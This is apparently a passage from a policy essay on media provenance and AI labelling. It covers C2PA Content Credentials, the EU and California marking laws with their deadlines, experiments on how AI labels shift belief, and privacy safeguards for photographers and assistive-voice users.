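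People without a certificate also risk having their files distrusted. C2PA says it does not want a two-tier system in which viewers always trust unsigned files less. But in its own guide, the answer to whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials begins with "Maybe". This matters more as the system spreads. Suppose 1,000 pictures of a protest circulate, 900 genuine and 100 fake, and nobody signs a fake. As more of the genuine pictures are signed, fakes make up a larger share of the unsigned ones.

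| Share of genuine pictures with a signature | Unsigned genuine pictures | Unsigned fakes | Chance that an unsigned picture is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| 10% | 810 | 100 | 11% |
| 90% | 90 | 100 | 53% |

At first, a missing signature is almost no evidence that a picture is fake. Once most honest photographers sign their pictures, it becomes a reasonable ground for suspicion, which also falls on the 90 honest people who have old phones or good reasons to stay anonymous. They would be under pressure to sign even if no law required it. The figures assume that nobody signs a fake and that signatures survive sharing. But most platforms strip these records, so a missing signature is weaker evidence than the last row suggests.

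### Whether people see a plot

The World Privacy Forum, WITNESS and Golaszewski's team raise ordinary expert objections to what the system openly does, or to what someone could later do with it. WITNESS writes that provenance systems could increase surveillance "if implemented without the right safeguards", which implies that better design would help. C2PA published many of the same warnings itself, which would be unlikely if it secretly planned to track photographers.

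Outside these circles, the signs of resistance are scattered and mostly concern other things. After Anthropic explained how it would mark text from its Claude models, experts had to rebut claims that watermarks reduce the quality of AI writing (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). The Californian committee's June 2026 analysis lists no registered opponents of the labelling bill, but companies and campaign groups register positions there far more often than ordinary residents do. None of this measures public opinion. A pollster would have to ask people whether they think hidden records are a cover for surveillance, ideally with balanced answer options, since the choice of options distorted the British survey on 5G.

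Provenance has some of the features that made older measures vulnerable. The records are invisible to most people, large companies design them, and they can contain data about individuals. Officials could also provoke suspicion by claiming too much. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarised California's plan as labelling all AI content "fake" and much real content "real". A campaigner could quote that summary as proof that the state wants to decide what is true. The summary is also inaccurate, because neither a signature nor a label shows whether a claim is true.

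### What labels do to belief

Experiments suggest that viewers make the same mistake. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues surveyed more than 1,300 Americans and Europeans, showing them 24 mock social media posts. Half of the posts made true claims and half made false ones, and each half had six AI-generated images and six human-made ones. Labelling the AI images reduced belief in the false claims they accompanied, as intended. It also made people more sceptical of true claims with labelled AI images, and more willing to believe false claims with human-made images. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), an article on social media labels, concludes that provenance labels can affect judgements beyond what they establish about accuracy.

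Labels on text have a similar effect. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment with a random sample of 3,861 British adults, which represents the public better than the volunteers in most such studies. Everyone read a news article about a proposed policy, which was labeled as AI-generated for half of them. The label made the article seem less accurate and reduced interest in the policy, but it did not change support for the policy or increase general concern about misinformation. The experiment used only one article, but the result gives little support to the fear that labels make people distrust everything online.

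An older study, *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, gave 4,976 Americans and Britons 16 headlines each, half of them true. An AI label reduced belief in both true and false headlines, even when a person had written them. Labelling a headline false had about three times the effect. Participants did not take "AI-generated" to mean "false", but they assumed that AI had done all the work without supervision. A label that states how much AI contributed might therefore reduce belief less.

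Signed records need separate tests because they give a history rather than a single warning. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), 595 people in the United States and Britain rated pictures and videos in a mock Twitter feed, then rated them again with provenance information. The information often made people doubt deceptive media, especially when it showed that someone had combined several images. But when the record was incomplete or invalid, some participants also stopped believing honest media. Together with the Arizona picture, this suggests that an expired record could discredit a genuine photograph. The order of the two rounds may have influenced the ratings, and real users scroll past most posts without being asked to judge them.

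*Unspectacular Feed* summarises experiments in which labels identifying posts as AI-generated and labels warning that posts could mislead both reduced belief in misleading posts, but the warnings were better at discouraging people from sharing them. However, someone has to decide which posts are misleading, which invites the accusations of censorship that other testers have faced.

Explaining why an AI image was used can soften readers' reaction to it. *Unspectacular Feed* describes a study by Li and Lu in which readers responded better when a news organisation said it had used a generated image to protect someone's privacy than when it said it wanted to save money. They still trusted the organisation less than if it had used a photograph. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) cites studies in which people engaged less with labelled content, which may give creators another reason to avoid labels.

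### What the laws require

Legislators in Europe and California have already made some marking compulsory, mainly for AI companies. The table gives the main dates.

| Date | Place | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | EU | New AI systems must mark their output; organisations that publish deepfakes must label them |
| 2 August 2026 | California | AI providers with more than a million monthly users must put hidden marks in pictures, video and audio |
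| 30 September 2026 | California | The duty extends to smaller providers |
| 2 December 2026 | EU | The marking duty extends to AI systems that were on the market before August |
| 1 January 2027 | California | Large platforms must detect and show standard provenance data |
| 2 February 2027 | EU | Providers must make their watermark detectors work together |
| 1 January 2028 | California | New cameras, phones and recorders must embed hidden records by default |

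The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* explain the duties in Article 50 of the EU AI Act. Organisations must also disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless it has had human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. Under the guidelines, a cursory sign-off is not enough. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) reports that about 190 organisations had signed a voluntary code by 31 July. Under the code, providers should generally mark output in two ways, such as with a signed record and an invisible watermark, because no single method is good enough. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, confirms that the grace period for older systems ended on 2 December. Companies that break the marking rule risk fines of up to €15 million or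 3 percent of their worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

The Californian dates come from three laws. The California Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) gives a start date one day earlier than the statute's. It also quotes the chairs of the European working group on marking, who say the Californian law helped them define and negotiate their own rules. AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025) summarizes the duties that the 2025 law places on platforms and camera makers, and CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025) adds that platforms must let users view the provenance data and must not remove it. Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and each day counts as a new violation.

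Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains how the latest law, SB 1000, changed the rules. The hidden mark must name the provider and the AI system, give the date and a unique identifier, and state whether the system created or altered the content. Providers no longer have to offer users a visible label. The bill's author had argued that visible labels make people assume unlabelled content is authentic, and Höltervennhoff and colleagues found something similar.

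None of these duties requires photographers to attach their names to their pictures. Under the text of SB 1000 published by CalMatters (2026), the free tools for checking AI content may not display personal information unless the person concerned has expressly agreed. The notice must warn people that they cannot retract the information from copies already in circulation. The 2028 rule for cameras is a larger step because it covers ordinary people's pictures. It concerns a record of the device and the time, which users should be able to switch off, but many will never look for the setting.

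Marking can also expose people who speak through AI voices, including some with motor neurone disease or cerebral palsy. Disability Rights California objected that a mark could present their own words as synthetic and reveal a disability. Legislators addressed this before the rule caused much harm by exempting systems designed mainly as assistive technology until 2029. From then on, the hidden mark must state that the system is assistive.

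### Safeguards for provenance

Leaving identity out by default protects witnesses best, and C2PA's core standard already does this, but an anonymous record gives viewers less reason to believe its source. Designers also have to prevent indirect identification. If a phone signed every picture with the same key, anyone who linked one picture to its owner could link all the others. Google's Pixel 10 phones therefore use a new key for each picture, much as tracing apps kept changing their codes. Location should also be off by default, because a precise position can identify someone as surely as a name.

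Redaction helps when someone has recorded too much. A human rights group could remove the nurse's details before publishing her video and then sign the new version. This works only if she reaches the group safely and nobody has copied the original. According to C2PA's harms study, redacted information "may still be accessible" in some cases, and the World Privacy Forum notes that the rules do not allow people to redact every kind of statement. It is therefore safer not to record a detail than to remove it later. Golaszewski and colleagues propose handling redaction with additional signatures, which would let people remove a location without leaving that part of the file open to undetected changes.

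Having several trust lists would prevent one coalition from deciding who counts as a reliable source. The International Press Telecommunications Council, a news industry body, already keeps a list of verified publishers, and a viewer's program could show which lists include a signer. But a government could run its own list and leave out newspapers that criticise it. More lists would also produce more conflicting answers, which people already get from programs that are supposed to follow the same rules. Independent testing of those programs and a way for excluded publishers to appeal should come first.

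Platforms can choose not to hide a file, rank it lower or attach a warning merely because it has no provenance record. But a forger can then escape scrutiny by removing the record. Provenance is therefore better for helping honest people prove where a picture came from than for catching liars. A plain "no record available" would be fairer than a warning symbol, but designers would still need to test how readers understand it, because incomplete records made some participants who used the mock Twitter feed disbelieve truthful pictures.
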